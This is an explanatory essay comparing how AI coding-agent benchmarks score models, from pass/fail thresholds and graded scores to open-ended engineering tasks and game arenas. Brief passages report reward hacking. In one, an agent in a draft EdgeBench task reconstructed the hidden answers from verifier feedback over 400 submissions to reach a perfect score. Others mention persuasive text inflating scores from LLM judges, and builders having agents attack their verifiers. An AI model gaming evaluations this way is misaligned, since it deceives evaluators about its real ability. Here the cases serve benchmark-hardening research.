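The central test uses ALE-Bench, whose official score is average contest performance. Under that score, the top ten of 145 models form three tiers. When the same ten are scored pass/fail against a reference, the median human, they form one tier, and five models pass 39 of the 40 problems. The graded score restores all three tiers. The lost information was in the margin above the reference, because crediting only that margin and keeping pass/fail below it helps, while partial credit below the reference doesn't.

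When the researchers resampled the tasks, pass/fail scoring produced one tier every time, while graded scoring produced at least two tiers in 99.6% of resamples. The third tier is less certain because there are only 40 tasks.

An even looser passing standard has a similar effect. Stanford AIMS Lab's *ALE-Bench* page records only whether a program was acceptable, without comparing it to any human. At least 36 models score between 91.5% and 100%, and OpenAI's small o4-mini, at 98%, ranks above Anthropic's much newer Claude Fable 5, at 96%.

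The other benchmarks gave mixed results. The table shows how many tiers each score divides the top ten models into, or all seven models for SWE-fficiency. It includes a set of tasks from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Official score | Pass/fail | Partial credit up to the reference | Graded score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
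| AlgoTune | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench | 10.8% | 4 (pass/fail) | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| METR tasks | 3.7% | 3 (pass/fail) | 3 | 3 | no data above the reference |

Graded credit moves up one tier on AlgoTune, where most runs beat the reference. It drops one tier on MLE-bench, where medals already separate the leaders and extreme values on some Kaggle metrics add noise. Few runs on the METR tasks beat the reference, so graded credit has little margin to reward there.

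These results show that a low bar can destroy a good ranking, but they include no case of graded credit repairing a saturated pass/fail benchmark, so they only partly support keeping old tasks. ALE-Bench has never officially used a pass/fail bar at the median human, but Dong and colleagues imposed one to see what it would hide. The two benchmarks in the table that do use pass/fail had not saturated.

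SWE-fficiency shows that a continuous score can also hide differences. Its official score yields only one tier because it combines tasks with a harmonic mean, which divides the number of tasks by the sum of 1/r, where r is the agent's speedup relative to the expert's. The benchmark sets a floor of 0.001 on r. If an agent matches the expert on 497 of 498 tasks and falls to the floor on the other, its score drops from 1 to 498/(497 + 1,000), or 0.33.

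*Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) found that such tasks still dominate the score, despite the floor that Ma and colleagues intended to prevent this. Across the eight submissions studied, the worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight in the score. Raising the floor to 0.5 changed the rank of six submissions and moved GPT-5 from second to fifth.

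The same audit gives some support to the argument about the cap. Chen and colleagues examined 450 tasks with reliable references from SWE-fficiency and GSO, a similar benchmark that grades pass/fail against the expert's speedup. On 384 of them, at least one of ten public submissions matched or beat the expert. No single agent did this on as many tasks, but a threshold at the expert's level leaves limited room for improvement if agents can combine their strengths.

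### Why a higher bar only moves the problem

If the median human is too easy to beat, a benchmark can compare programs with the contest winner instead. Dong and colleagues tested this on ALE-Bench by splitting 141 models into 46 released by the end of 2025 and 95 released later.

| Scoring rule | Tiers in the earlier top ten | Tiers in the later top ten | Earlier models that score zero on every task |
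|---|---|---|---|
| Pass at the median human | 1 | 1 | 9% |
| Pass at the contest winner | 1 | 2 | 89% |
| Pass at a bar tuned to the earlier models | 2 | 1 | 0% |
| Graded score | 2 | 3 | 0% |

A pass/fail task helps rank two models only if one passes and the other fails. If the bar is set at the level of the contest winner, nearly all the earlier models fail every task, so their scores can't rank them. If the bar is set to separate the earlier models, the later top ten fall into a single tier. Any one bar separates models only within a limited range of ability, and raising it shifts that range without widening it.

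Giving each task its own passing threshold doesn't prevent ties among the top models. When the researchers set each threshold at a level that half the earlier models reached, the top ten later models still tied. Using six thresholds per task separated the later models into three tiers. A continuous score extends this approach by putting a threshold at every possible result.

AI systems have already beaten the best human score in some contests. An agent entered by Sakana AI, which developed ALE-Bench with AtCoder, finished first against 804 people in a live contest. For another of the contests, *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) lists a GPT-6 Astra score that beats the human winner's. If the pass mark were the winner's score, these programs would get the same point as one that only equaled it.

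The comparison is weaker evidence against replacing a benchmark altogether, because it changes only the bar. A new version usually also brings new tasks, which may test other skills or avoid contamination. Many of the later models' release dates are reconstructed, but the 32 models with verifiable dates also give three tiers for the graded score and one for the median-human bar.

A benchmark can also combine new tasks with finer scoring. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) gives partial credit on new tasks written by experts, and the seven models it tests fall into four tiers. Four of those models score within 0.9 points of each other on DeepSWE 1.1 but span 34.8 points on ExpertCrowd-SWE. Partial credit is one likely reason for the wider spread, but the tasks and harness also differ, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

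### The Terminal-Bench re-run

Terminal-Bench 2.0 comes closer to a test on a real saturated benchmark, since its top ten agents form one tier. Dong and colleagues read the tests for all 89 tasks and found 18 tasks whose tests compute a quantity, compare it with a threshold and then discard it. They re-ran 13 of these tasks, changing the tests only to print the quantity. Four models attempted each task three times, for 156 runs costing about $115 in total. Each run had its own processor core.

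Pass/fail results separated GPT-5.3-Codex from the other three models, Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but couldn't separate those three from each other. The measurements that pass/fail scoring discards showed large differences among them. On the portfolio-optimization task, all their runs passed, but Claude Opus 5 had a median speedup of 10.9, while the other two had 1.3, about the same as the reference solution. On a task of recovering a neural network, the models' median errors ranged from 0.016 to 0.60. Across all four models, 69% of the passing runs beat the reference.

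The overall ranking improved much less. Pass/fail separated three of the six pairs of models, and adding the quantities separated four. The fourth pair, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.031), and the difference disappeared when the researchers compared only passing runs. Three attempts per task are too few to settle the order. The re-run is good evidence that Terminal-Bench discards large differences on particular tasks, but only weak evidence that recording those differences would rank the leading models.

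Finer scoring also can't repair a task whose test is wrong. In query-optimize, the slow-query task that Dong and colleagues use to illustrate the discarded runtime, the instructions specified a PostgreSQL query, but the tests checked against the output of a different system, Spark SQL. Terminal-Bench (2026) corrected this in version 2.1, along with problems in 27 other tasks.

### A gate, an objective and a meter

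Dong and colleagues propose a design that assesses separately whether the work is acceptable, how good it is and what it cost. Their example is designing a bracket that must carry a given load and be as light as possible.

The gate is a pass/fail check on the hard requirements. For the bracket, a physics simulation tests whether it carries the load, and further checks make sure the agent hasn't tampered with the test. A submission that fails scores zero. Most of the work of making the verifier hard to fool should go into this gate.

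The objective uses the graded score to measure the quality of any solution that passes the gate. If the baseline bracket weighs 400 grams and the reference 200, a sound 100-gram bracket scores 2, while a 50-gram bracket that snaps fails the gate and scores nothing. The builder writes the objective once for a whole domain and freezes the baseline and reference as of a stated date, so that later versions can use the same scale. In the Terminal-Bench re-run, exposing the measured quantity took one or two lines of code per task.

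The meter records the money, tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), steps and time that a run uses, and keeps them separate from the quality score. Six of the ten agents tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0 log their tokens, and the median tokens per run differed 7.3-fold among them. For the four that the researchers could price, the median run cost between $0.44 and $2.47. The cheapest agent per run used the model with the most expensive tokens, so token prices would have been a poor guide to the cost of a run.

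Reporting quality and cost separately is more useful than combining them in a single number, because a single number requires a fixed exchange rate between them, and users differ in what they will pay for a better result. When Dong and colleagues varied the rate between 0.5 and 2 on ALE-Bench, 129 of 137 neighboring pairs of models changed places. Among the later models, the combined ranking had a rank correlation of −0.35 with the contests' own ratings.

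Dong and colleagues let language models help write the gate and the objective but not score submissions, so that an agent can't raise its score by persuading a model. They describe this rule as a position they haven't tested.

### When a strict pass mark is better

Some benchmark builders compute a continuous score but still rank models by pass rate. *FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives agents the published code from a research paper with the paper's main contribution deleted. In most of the 48 tasks, the agent must write a replacement that beats the deleted code on every measure, including on unseen workloads. In one video-generation task, the replacement must be at least 4% faster while keeping three measures of image quality close to the original.

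Most runs that beat the original code on the combined score still miss at least one of these requirements. Averaging can hide a serious weakness, which is a good argument against relying on a combined score. For the video task, Dong and colleagues' gate makes the quality limits compulsory and grades only speed. This doesn't settle how to grade a task with several goals that all matter and have no natural limits.

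*FrontierCS 2* also has an example of how a pass mark hides differences between solutions. One task concerns a database that people can search without revealing what they looked up, and the agent must, among other things, reduce the data that each lookup sends. Meta's Muse Wonder replaced much of the server's reply with two checksums, and no other passing run shrank the lookup by nearly as much. It received the same pass as runs that saved a few bytes. The combined score didn't reflect the idea either, since GPT-6.1 Sol scored slightly higher with a far smaller saving. Mang and colleagues discovered the idea only by reading the code.

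Their pass mark still leaves plenty of headroom. The best agent passes 58% of its runs, and there are 16 tasks that no agent passes. This fits the pattern in the rescored benchmarks, where credit for scoring above the reference added little until agents regularly reached it.

*sudo L7* (2026), a set of 60 tasks meant to resemble the work of senior engineers, has a different reason for strictness. A confident claim that the work doesn't support can fail an otherwise strong attempt, just as one overstated claim makes a reviewer doubt the rest of a colleague's report. Partial credit would let the attempt's strengths offset that mistake. This objection applies only to giving credit for work that falls short. A benchmark can fail such work and still give graded scores to everything that passes.

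A more basic limit of graded scoring is that many coding tasks have no suitable quantity to grade. Only 18 of the 89 Terminal-Bench tasks set a pass threshold on such a quantity. Dong and colleagues found no tasks that do so in samples of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench, another agent benchmark, although samples this small could miss such tasks if they are rare. A bug fix, for example, either restores the right behavior or doesn't. For tasks like this, the design offers a stronger gate and a record of costs, but no measure of quality.

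To get an open-ended score, a builder has to restate the task around something measurable, as Ma and colleagues did by asking agents to speed up working code instead of repairing broken code. Terminal-Bench's maintainers have begun to set similar tasks. Their *Benchmarks* page lists a challenge whose single task is to make the Rust compiler faster while it still passes its full test suite.

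## The case for open-ended engineering tasks with no pass mark

A benchmark builder can use engineering work that already has a quantity to improve, such as the speed of a database or the cost of a building, instead of adapting old tasks. *Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 47 such tasks, argues that most of the value in engineering comes from improving designs that already work, for example by removing 15% of the material from a truss while still meeting its safety code. Many of these problems have no known optimum, so a later model can still do better. A simulator can also calculate how much load a truss can carry without comparing it to anyone else's design, which avoids the SWE-bench fault of rejecting good solutions that differ from the developer's.

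Two benchmarks from 2025 were early steps in this direction. EngDesign used simulations to check designs from several engineering fields, and BuildArena tested construction tasks in a physics simulation. *Frontier-Eng* later combined seven EngDesign problems, including image denoising and robot path planning, into one of its own tasks. Three of the nine models it tested tied for first place on that task, so simulator-based tasks don't always separate the best models.

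The main example is OWE-Bench, which the company Mercor published in November 2026. Mercor supplies expert-written tasks, so it has an interest in showing that they still challenge the best models. Its earlier coding benchmark, APEX-SWE, used software engineers hired through its platform (Hiremath, Kottamasu et al., 2026), and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* lists similar tests for law, accounting and medicine.

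### How OWE-Bench works

OWE-Bench has 26 tasks: eight in software engineering, five in physical engineering, six in machine learning and seven in scientific computing. Tasks include speeding up the MicroPython interpreter, training a small language model to solve chess puzzles, filling in cloud-covered parts of satellite images and locating a series of earthquakes. Time limits range from 4 to 18 hours, with a median of 8. The harness is a modified version of FrontierSWE's, a software benchmark with 34 tasks and a 20-hour limit on each, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)*.

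The agent receives a starting solution, documentation, and some data or test cases. It can search a stored copy of the web from October 1, 2026, but can't download code or models. When Cole and colleagues told two models to research earlier work before writing any code, the models searched in 79 of 80 trials, but their scores did not measurably differ from those without web access. The difficulty seems to be adapting known methods to the problem rather than finding them.

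When the agent submits, the harness freezes its files and passes them to a separate verifier with no internet access. The verifier runs the program, compares shapes or simulates the design on hidden cases that the agent could not query. Scores average 18 points lower on these cases than on those the agents could test. The scoring uses no language model, because such judges can favor their own outputs, miss errors in code and give higher scores in response to persuasive text inserted in a submission.

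### Baselines and ceilings

The verifier gives each submission a raw reward r. To make tasks comparable, Cole and colleagues set a baseline b, usually the reward of the starting solution, and a ceiling c, their estimate of the best performance that current technology allows. The score is

score = max(0, min(1, (r − b)/(c − b)))

In the aircraft task, b is 0.227 and c is 1. A design with a reward of 0.6 scores (0.6 − 0.227)/(1 − 0.227) = 0.48, or 48%. A design with a reward of 0.2 is worse than the starting aircraft and scores 0%.

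This formula is linear, but the raw reward doesn't have to be. Five tasks have an estimated physical or computational limit, and their reward depends on p, the share of the distance from the baseline to that limit that the agent has covered:

r = ln(1/(1 − p)) / ln 20

Covering half the distance earns a reward of ln 2/ln 20, or 0.23. Covering half of what remains earns another 0.23, although that step is half as long. The same amount of progress therefore earns more near the limit, where improvements are usually harder. The reward reaches 1 when p is 95%.

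The ceilings rest on five kinds of evidence:

| Basis of the ceiling | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| An exact answer | 6 | The trained model solves every chess puzzle |
| An engineering bound | 6 | A chemistry program closes 95% of the gap to an estimated 20.5-fold speedup |
| The best known result plus a margin | 4 | Every concrete building costs 0.37% less than the best known design |
| A model or reference solution of what is attainable | 8 | MicroPython runs with 6.47 times fewer instructions |
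| A target chosen by the task's authors | 2 | The aircraft earns the full 100 points, based on reference designs for each mission |

OWE-Bench has no pass mark, but its score is capped, so a concrete building 5% cheaper than the best known design would score the same as one 0.37% cheaper. Dong and colleagues propose a clipped log-ratio score that keeps rising for some distance above its reference, so a low reference does less harm.

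Cole and colleagues acknowledge that their ceilings may be too low, which can saturate a task, or too high, which leaves headroom that no model can use. For a task about a program that draws graphics, their cost model gives a possible reduction of 3.7- to 8.3-fold, and they set the ceiling at 6.64. If the true limit is 3.7, even a perfect agent will get a mediocre score.

At least one task is already close to its ceiling. In it, the agent must arrange a program's functions so that the program loads fewer pages of memory at startup. GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 82% over 48 full-length runs. Every run reached the maximum reward on the cases the model could see, so that reward could no longer distinguish between the runs.

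OWE-Bench's ceilings still generally leave more room for improvement than a finished human solution would. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the reference solution scores 1.0, so an agent that does everything the expert did cannot score any higher. Most OWE-Bench ceilings are exact answers, engineering bounds or estimates of attainable performance, and an agent can improve on the known solution without reaching the ceiling.

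### From a brief to a score

The aircraft task takes its mission from Design/Build/Fly, a student competition in aerospace engineering. The agent must design an electric aircraft and choose its operating settings within eight hours. It receives a brief, a starting design that already flies, a parts catalog and the autopilot's code, but not the simulator that will grade the aircraft.

The agent can measure parts with a limited number of bench tests. It writes its own models of the physics, uses them to revise the design, and checks the result in up to twelve test flights. Twelve flights are too few to try designs at random, so the agent has to decide which uncertainties matter enough to justify a flight.

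After submission, a private simulator flies the aircraft 34 times across three missions, varying the wind, the accuracy of the build and the behavior of the mechanisms, so an aircraft that does well only in calm air loses points. The average score across all models was 29%. Only one of 112 attempts, a design by Claude Fable 5.2, reached the ceiling.

The concrete-building task instead makes safety a condition for earning a score. The agent has four hours to improve a procedure that sizes beams, columns and other parts. The verifier then applies the procedure to ten hidden buildings of 6 to 20 stories, which differ in shape, materials, use and exposure to wind. Each design must pass structural and detailing checks based on the Brazilian concrete code, and among those that pass, cheaper designs score higher. Dong and colleagues recommend this combination of a gate and an objective.

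The two tasks also require different kinds of work. The aircraft agent submits one design that must cope with varied conditions, while the building agent submits a method that must work on unseen buildings.

### How Mercor chose the tasks

The task writers had a master's degree or PhD in their field, at least ten years of experience, or both. Each writer began with a proposal that identified the closest public work and explained what engineering would remain after adapting it. Where possible, the writers also ran existing public tools on their tasks, including the US Environmental Protection Agency's program for modeling air pollution and standard programs for locating earthquakes. No tool's reward exceeded 0.259 out of 1, although the tasks have changed somewhat since those tests.

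The builders then had agents try to raise their scores by cheating, in some cases with access to the verifier's source code. They also rejected any task on which a frontier agent's average score over three attempts was at least two-thirds of the way from the baseline to the ceiling. About 400 tasks passed the automated checks, but only 26 made it into the benchmark, each approved by three human reviewers.

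Low scores are therefore partly a result of how Mercor selected the tasks, and the selection may also have affected the ranking. The builders tested difficulty with GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, and rejected tasks that these models did well on. They used several models to reduce the bias against any one of them. Claude Fable 5.2, which finished first, was not among the four, but the next three models were. Some of its lead may come from not having been used to reject tasks.

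### The leaderboard

Cole and colleagues ran each of 14 models eight times on every task. The table shows seven of the models. The costs include model usage at list prices, but not the computers the agents worked on.

| Model | Score | 95% interval | Cost per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | 46.2–63.0% | $105.08 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | 36.5–51.9% | $234.63 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6% | 36.0–47.1% | $75.70 |
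| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | 34.3–48.0% | $52.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.0% | 30.8–47.2% | $38.65 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 29.1% | 24.1–34.1% | $87.70 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.4% | 9.3–15.4% | $1.37 |

The intervals of the top two models overlap, but large differences in difficulty between tasks widen those intervals. Comparing the two models task by task removes much of that variation and puts Fable 5.2's lead at between 3.7 and 17.1 points. Fable 5.2 scored higher on 16 of the 26 tasks. The next three models are within 3.0 points of one another, so their order may well be due to chance.

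A benchmark can thus have plenty of headroom and still fail to rank some of the leading models. More attempts per task would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from having only 26 tasks. Halving the width of the intervals would take about four times as many tasks, and each one needs an expert to write it and many hours of computing to run.

The headroom may not last long. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, and the newer model scores 25.5 points higher. Two more gains of that size would exceed the maximum score. This projection is rough, because filtering out tasks that Fable 5.1 did well on may have exaggerated the gain, and some ceilings may be unreachable. If an evaluator keeps the best of eight attempts on each task, Fable 5.2 already scores 68.3%.

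### The time limit is part of the task

Without a pass mark, nothing tells the agent that its work is good enough, so it must decide when to stop. Cole and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving six models between 1/128 and half of the usual time. The score of every model rose each time the limit doubled, but the order of the models changed. Four of them show the pattern:

| Share of the full time limit | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Astra | Sol |
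|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/128 | 2.9% | 2.3% | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| 1/16 | 14.3% | 9.5% | 21.1% | 17.7% |
| 1/8 | 22.1% | 14.4% | 27.6% | 26.6% |
| 1/4 | 34.1% | 21.4% | 32.3% | 32.1% |
| 1/2 | 43.5% | 31.6% | 38.6% | 37.2% |
| Full | 54.6% | 41.6% | 44.2% | 41.2% |

Both GPT models beat both Claude models when given an eighth of the time, but Fable 5.2 leads by ten points when given the full time. The benchmark might have ranked a different model first if its tasks had lasted one hour instead of eight.

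The GPT models work almost until the time limit, while the Claude models stop earlier. Fable 5.2 uses between 82% and 88% of its time, whether the limit is minutes or hours. It gains more from each doubling of the limit as the limits get longer, whereas the GPT models gain roughly the same each time.

A time limit can affect the result even if the agent never reaches it. On the aircraft task, Opus 5.5 scored 14.3 points higher when its instructions gave it eight hours instead of four, although 38 of its 48 eight-hour runs finished within four. With the longer limit, it planned its work differently, spreading its twelve test flights over a median of 79 minutes instead of 51. It usually submitted soon after the last flight, and explained in one run, "I have about three hours left but no flight tests remaining." Raising the limit to sixteen hours added another 10.8 points.

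This doesn't hold for every model. GLM-5.3 worked on the aircraft for about 1.6 hours whether it had eight hours or sixteen, and scored the same. The time limit therefore affects the gaps between models as well as their scores, and a result is hard to interpret without knowing the limit.

### Improving a design with the simulator's help

OWE-Bench keeps its final test hidden, whereas *Frontier-Eng*, published in April 2026 by Navers Lab at Einsia.AI, lets agents learn from the evaluator. Its 47 tasks range from scheduling factory work to shaping light with optical components. Each task gives the agent a feasible design, one that meets all the hard requirements. The agent proposes a change, and the evaluator returns the new design's score and whether it is feasible. The main experiment allows 100 rounds, including those spent on infeasible designs, and the best feasible design counts as the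 result.

In one task, the agent writes a program that runs a data center. The program can postpone computing jobs, adjust the cooling and store energy in a battery. A simulator runs it in four eight-day scenarios and compares it with a controller that does almost nothing. If C is the fraction of carbon emissions saved and W is the fraction of water saved, each scenario scores

max(0, 100 × √(0.85C + 0.15W) − 5 × dropped jobs − 0.5 × overdue jobs)

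Suppose the program saves 20% of the carbon and 10% of the water. The sum under the root is 0.185, which gives 43 points. Dropping two jobs would reduce the score to 33. Because of the square root, doubling the 43 points would take four times the savings, so aggressive savings are less attractive if they put the service at risk.

Scores from a data center and a factory schedule have no common scale, so *Frontier-Eng* ranks the models on each task and averages the ranks. The best possible average is 1. This avoids errors from badly chosen ceilings, since none have to be estimated, but it doesn't show how much the models could still improve. A model that is slightly ahead on every task gets the same average as one that is far ahead, and the averages would not change if all the models improved while keeping the same order on each task.

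GPT-5.4 came first with an average rank of 3.54, just ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 with 3.63. The published ranking uses GPT-5.4's second run under the same rules. In its original run it averaged 5.68, which put it in the lower part of the table. If repeating a run can move a model that far, a gap of 0.09 is no evidence that one model is better than the other.

Models can also tie on open-ended tasks. In a task about how much spare stock to hold in a supply network, seven of the nine models finished with the same score. This can happen when several models find the same solution or fail to improve on the starting one.

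The benchmark's longest experiment tests the premise that an agent can always improve a design. It ran the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B for 500 rounds on each task. The frequency of improvements fell roughly as 1/t, where t is the round number. At that rate, an agent makes as many improvements between rounds 50 and 500 as between rounds 5 and 50. The improvements also became smaller, with the kth about 1/k the size of the first. Further gains were close to zero after 50 to 100 rounds.

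One model's progress on a task can thus nearly stop even when the task has, in principle, unlimited room for improvement. This result comes from one model and one search method, so it doesn't show that a stronger model would stop at the same point.

### Progress over twelve hours

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which ByteDance's Seed research group published in July, studies this kind of progress on a larger scale. It has 134 tasks in six families: science and machine learning, software, optimization, office work, mathematical proofs and games. Agents work on each task for at least 12 hours. Experts estimate that the tasks require an average of 57 hours of human effort each. Not all the tasks are open-ended in the same sense, since a mathematical proof can be complete.

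The design falls between those of OWE-Bench and *Frontier-Eng*. The agent tests its work with its own tools and can also submit it to a hidden verifier, which returns a score or other feedback during the run. This resembles work with a client or reviewer, but the feedback can reveal the answers. In a draft version of a fluid-dynamics task, an agent made more than 400 submissions and used the reported errors to reconstruct the hidden values. It then copied them into a table and scored a perfect 1.000. The best submission with a physical model scored 0.165. The builders revised or removed such tasks and limited the feedback.

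Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest average score after 12 hours, 51.3 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.5 with 48.4. Opus 4.8 scored 67.4 on software tasks but only 36.5 on optimization. These scores suggest plenty of room for improvement, but both models came out in the first half of 2026, and newer models would probably leave less.

Zhu and colleagues report that the average score follows a log-sigmoid curve, which is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of time:

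S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid/t)^β)

Here, S_max is the level the curve approaches, t_mid is the time at which it reaches half that level, and β controls how steeply it rises. For example, if S_max is 60, t_mid is two hours and β is 1, the score is 30 after two hours, 40 after four and about 51 after twelve.

The researchers derive the curve from a simple picture of learning. They divide a task into many small parts, each of which can help the agent complete others. Let x be the share of the attainable score that the agent has earned. Progress is slow at the start, when few completed parts can help, and slow at the end, when few parts remain. If the rate of progress is proportional to both x and 1 − x, then

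dx / d(log t) = βx(1 − x)

Solving this equation gives log(x/(1 − x)) = β log(t/t_mid), which rearranges into the curve above. The derivation also assumes that time matters on a logarithmic scale, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from six to twelve.

The fit is very close, with an average R² of 0.998, where 1 would be perfect. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours also predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point. But other formulas fit almost as well. This one has a typical error of 0.390 points, while three other S-shaped curves have errors between 0.398 and 0.404. The evidence for a predictable slowdown is therefore much stronger than the evidence for the theory behind the formula.

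The curve also describes only averages. On a task to reconstruct the signal of two merging black holes, a GPT-5.5 agent made 224 submissions, and only 27 improved its best score by at least 0.1 points. The score rose from 42.8 to 67.0 in uneven jumps. The largest jump came after the verifier's feedback showed that the black holes' velocity and separation curves were the weakest part of the answer, and the agent adjusted its figures for the black holes' masses to improve them.

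The fitted S_max describes what a given model can reach under the conditions of the test, and Zhu and colleagues warn against reading it as an absolute limit. A better model can have a higher S_max on the same tasks, and models are improving quickly. On 18 tasks where models start with similar scores, the average gain in the first two hours grew about eightfold between GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The researchers estimate that this gain doubles every three months, which can't continue for long on a scale that ends at 100.

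### Whether longer runs are just more attempts

A score that rises with time could reflect luck, since an agent that tries more solutions has more chances to find a good one. The long limits would then mainly measure how many attempts a model can make. All three benchmarks tested this by comparing one long run with several shorter ones that used the same total time or number of rounds.

On 17 *EdgeBench* tasks, Opus 4.8 scored 43.0 in one continuous 12-hour run and 36.1 in the best of six separate two-hour runs. Cole and colleagues had Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol work on five OWE-Bench tasks, either once with the full time or twice with half of it. The full-length run scored 5.7 points higher than the half-length run that did better on the visible cases, and 3.4 points higher than the half-length run with the better hidden score.

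The advantage of one long run was smaller in *Frontier-Eng*, where the researchers divided 256 rounds among different numbers of runs on ten tasks. With scores scaled so that the best arrangement gets 1, a single run scored 1.00, four runs 0.99 and sixteen runs 0.91. Splitting the budget barely lowered the score until the runs became very short, which fits the finding that most improvements come early. On the longer tasks of the other two benchmarks, agents gained more from building on their earlier work, so scores on those benchmarks reflect more than repeated guessing.

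## The case for games in which models' programs compete

OWE-Bench has no pass mark, but its builders still had to choose a baseline and a ceiling for every task. A competition needs neither. Each model writes a program that plays a game, the programs play one another, and the winners earn higher ratings. When a better model enters, the other models' programs have to play against its program too, so the benchmark gets harder as models improve.

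A match also compares two models directly. A pass/fail task can't rank two models that both pass it, whereas a match between their programs usually has a winner, however good both programs are. Close matches are the most informative. Under the Elo formula, if one side wins each game with probability p, the standard error of the rating gap estimated from n games is about

SE = 174 / √(n × p(1 − p))

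After 100 games between equals, the rating error is 35 points. If one side is ten times as likely to win as the other, the error is 60 points, because most of the results are predictable and add little information. A task that every leading model passes adds little information for the same reason. In games, new entrants keep supplying opponents of similar strength, so the results stay informative.

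Competitions can still saturate. Two perfect tic-tac-toe programs always draw, so tic-tac-toe can't distinguish between the models that wrote them. And a program that wins every game has no finite Elo rating, because a higher rating would always make its record more probable. The method therefore needs games too complex for programs to play perfectly, and opponents that sometimes beat the best entrant.

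### Writing the player instead of playing

Once a model has written its program, the program plays without further input from the model. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), Huang and Xiao call the ability to write such programs "compiled agency."

Playing well and writing a good player seem to be different skills. In *CATARENA*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) gave chess endgame positions to language models and to programs that the same models had written. The programs often chose different moves from the models that wrote them, while programs by different models had notable similarities. Most of the programs followed simple rules. It is unclear how the two skills are related, but how well a model plays seems to be a poor guide to the programs it writes.

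Programs also make better experimental subjects, because an evaluator can run them through thousands of games at little cost and store them to run again later. However, an evaluator learns little from a thousand games between two programs about what the models would write next time, and so must also ask the models to write new programs several times. In *CodeClash*, Yang and colleagues compared the programs each model wrote across ten separate tournaments with the same game and opponent. On a scale where identical files score 1, GPT-5's programs had an average similarity of 0.41 after the first round and 0.16 after the fifteenth.

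### A CodeClash tournament

CodeClash, published in November 2025, uses six games. In BattleSnake, snakes try to survive on a grid. In Core War, programs share a simulated computer's memory and try to disable one another. Halite is a contest for territory, RoboCode is a tank battle, and RobotRumble is a fight between teams of robots. The sixth is no-limit Texas Hold'em poker.

In the main experiment, two models compete over 15 rounds. Each starts with a copy of the same basic code base, which includes the game's documentation and example programs, and a short description of the goal. A round has three steps:

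1. In the edit phase, each model has up to 30 turns to change its code. On each turn, it writes down a thought and issues a terminal command. It can read the documentation, write tests or play practice games, but can't see its opponent's code.
2. In the competition phase, the arena runs both programs against each other, often for hundreds or thousands of games, and declares a winner or a tie.
3. The arena copies the results and the game logs into both code bases, and the next edit phase begins.

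The models don't remember earlier rounds, and only the code base carries over. A model that works out why it lost has to save the explanation in a file to use it later. It also has to organize its notes, tests and analysis scripts without being told how.

Most models did this badly. On average, Claude Sonnet 4.5 created more than 30 files per tournament and never used 18 of them after the round it made them in. By the end of one BattleSnake tournament, it had 52 files, including 13 with names beginning "analyze_", most of which did the same job on different logs. But models get no credit in the arena for tidy code. Sonnet 4.5 finished first, while o3, which created fewer than five files per tournament, finished third. A high rating therefore isn't evidence that a model writes code other people could maintain.

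### How an arena checks a program

Adding a game to CodeClash requires only the commands that run a match and a rule for deciding who won. Nobody has to write a reference solution or even know what a good strategy looks like. The game's rules replace hidden tests, and a program that doesn't run properly loses the round.

Suppose two BattleSnake programs play 1,000 games. The first wins 520, the second wins 450, and 30 are tied. A tie counts as half a point for each program, so the first scores 53.5%, the second scores 46.5%, and the first wins the round. The model that wins more rounds wins the tournament. If both win the same number, the winner of the last round that wasn't a tie wins the tournament. The Elo ratings depend only on the tournament results.

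This procedure discards the margin of victory twice. A round won by 53.5% to 46.5% counts the same as one won by 99% to 1%, and a tournament won by eight rounds to seven counts the same as a clean sweep. Dong and colleagues criticize pass/fail tests for discarding the same kind of information. Discarding it does less harm in a competition, because each opponent sets a different threshold, and a model that barely beats one opponent will probably lose to a slightly better one.

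In *ProxyWar* (Peng, Wang and Wu, 2026), a model receives a game's rules and writes a program, which must pass unit tests before it can enter the tournament. If the program fails, the model gets the error messages and can repair the code. All programs in the tournament play under the same resource limits. The tests separate models that can't write a working program from those whose programs work but have a poor strategy, whereas in CodeClash both kinds of model lose rounds.

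The tournament then measures differences that the unit tests miss. Peng and colleagues describe two chess programs that both make only legal moves, but one wins 60% of its games and the other 40%. If they had played those games against each other, the gap would be about 70 Elo points. Slow programs also do worse, because they run out of time or search fewer moves. Across a range of models, Peng and colleagues found notable discrepancies between scores on standard coding benchmarks and performance in the games.

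### The 2025 ratings

Yang and colleagues tested eight models. There are 28 ways to pair them, and each pair played ten tournaments in each of the six arenas, for a total of 1,680 tournaments and 25,200 rounds. At an average of 75 minutes per tournament, this took about 2,100 hours of running time. The fitted ratings were:

| Model | Overall | BattleSnake | Core War | Halite | Poker | RoboCode | RobotRumble |
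|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1389 | 1470 | 1641 | 1408 | 1248 | 1361 | 1423 |
| GPT-5 | 1360 | 1339 | 1199 | 1522 | 1599 | 1409 | 1293 |
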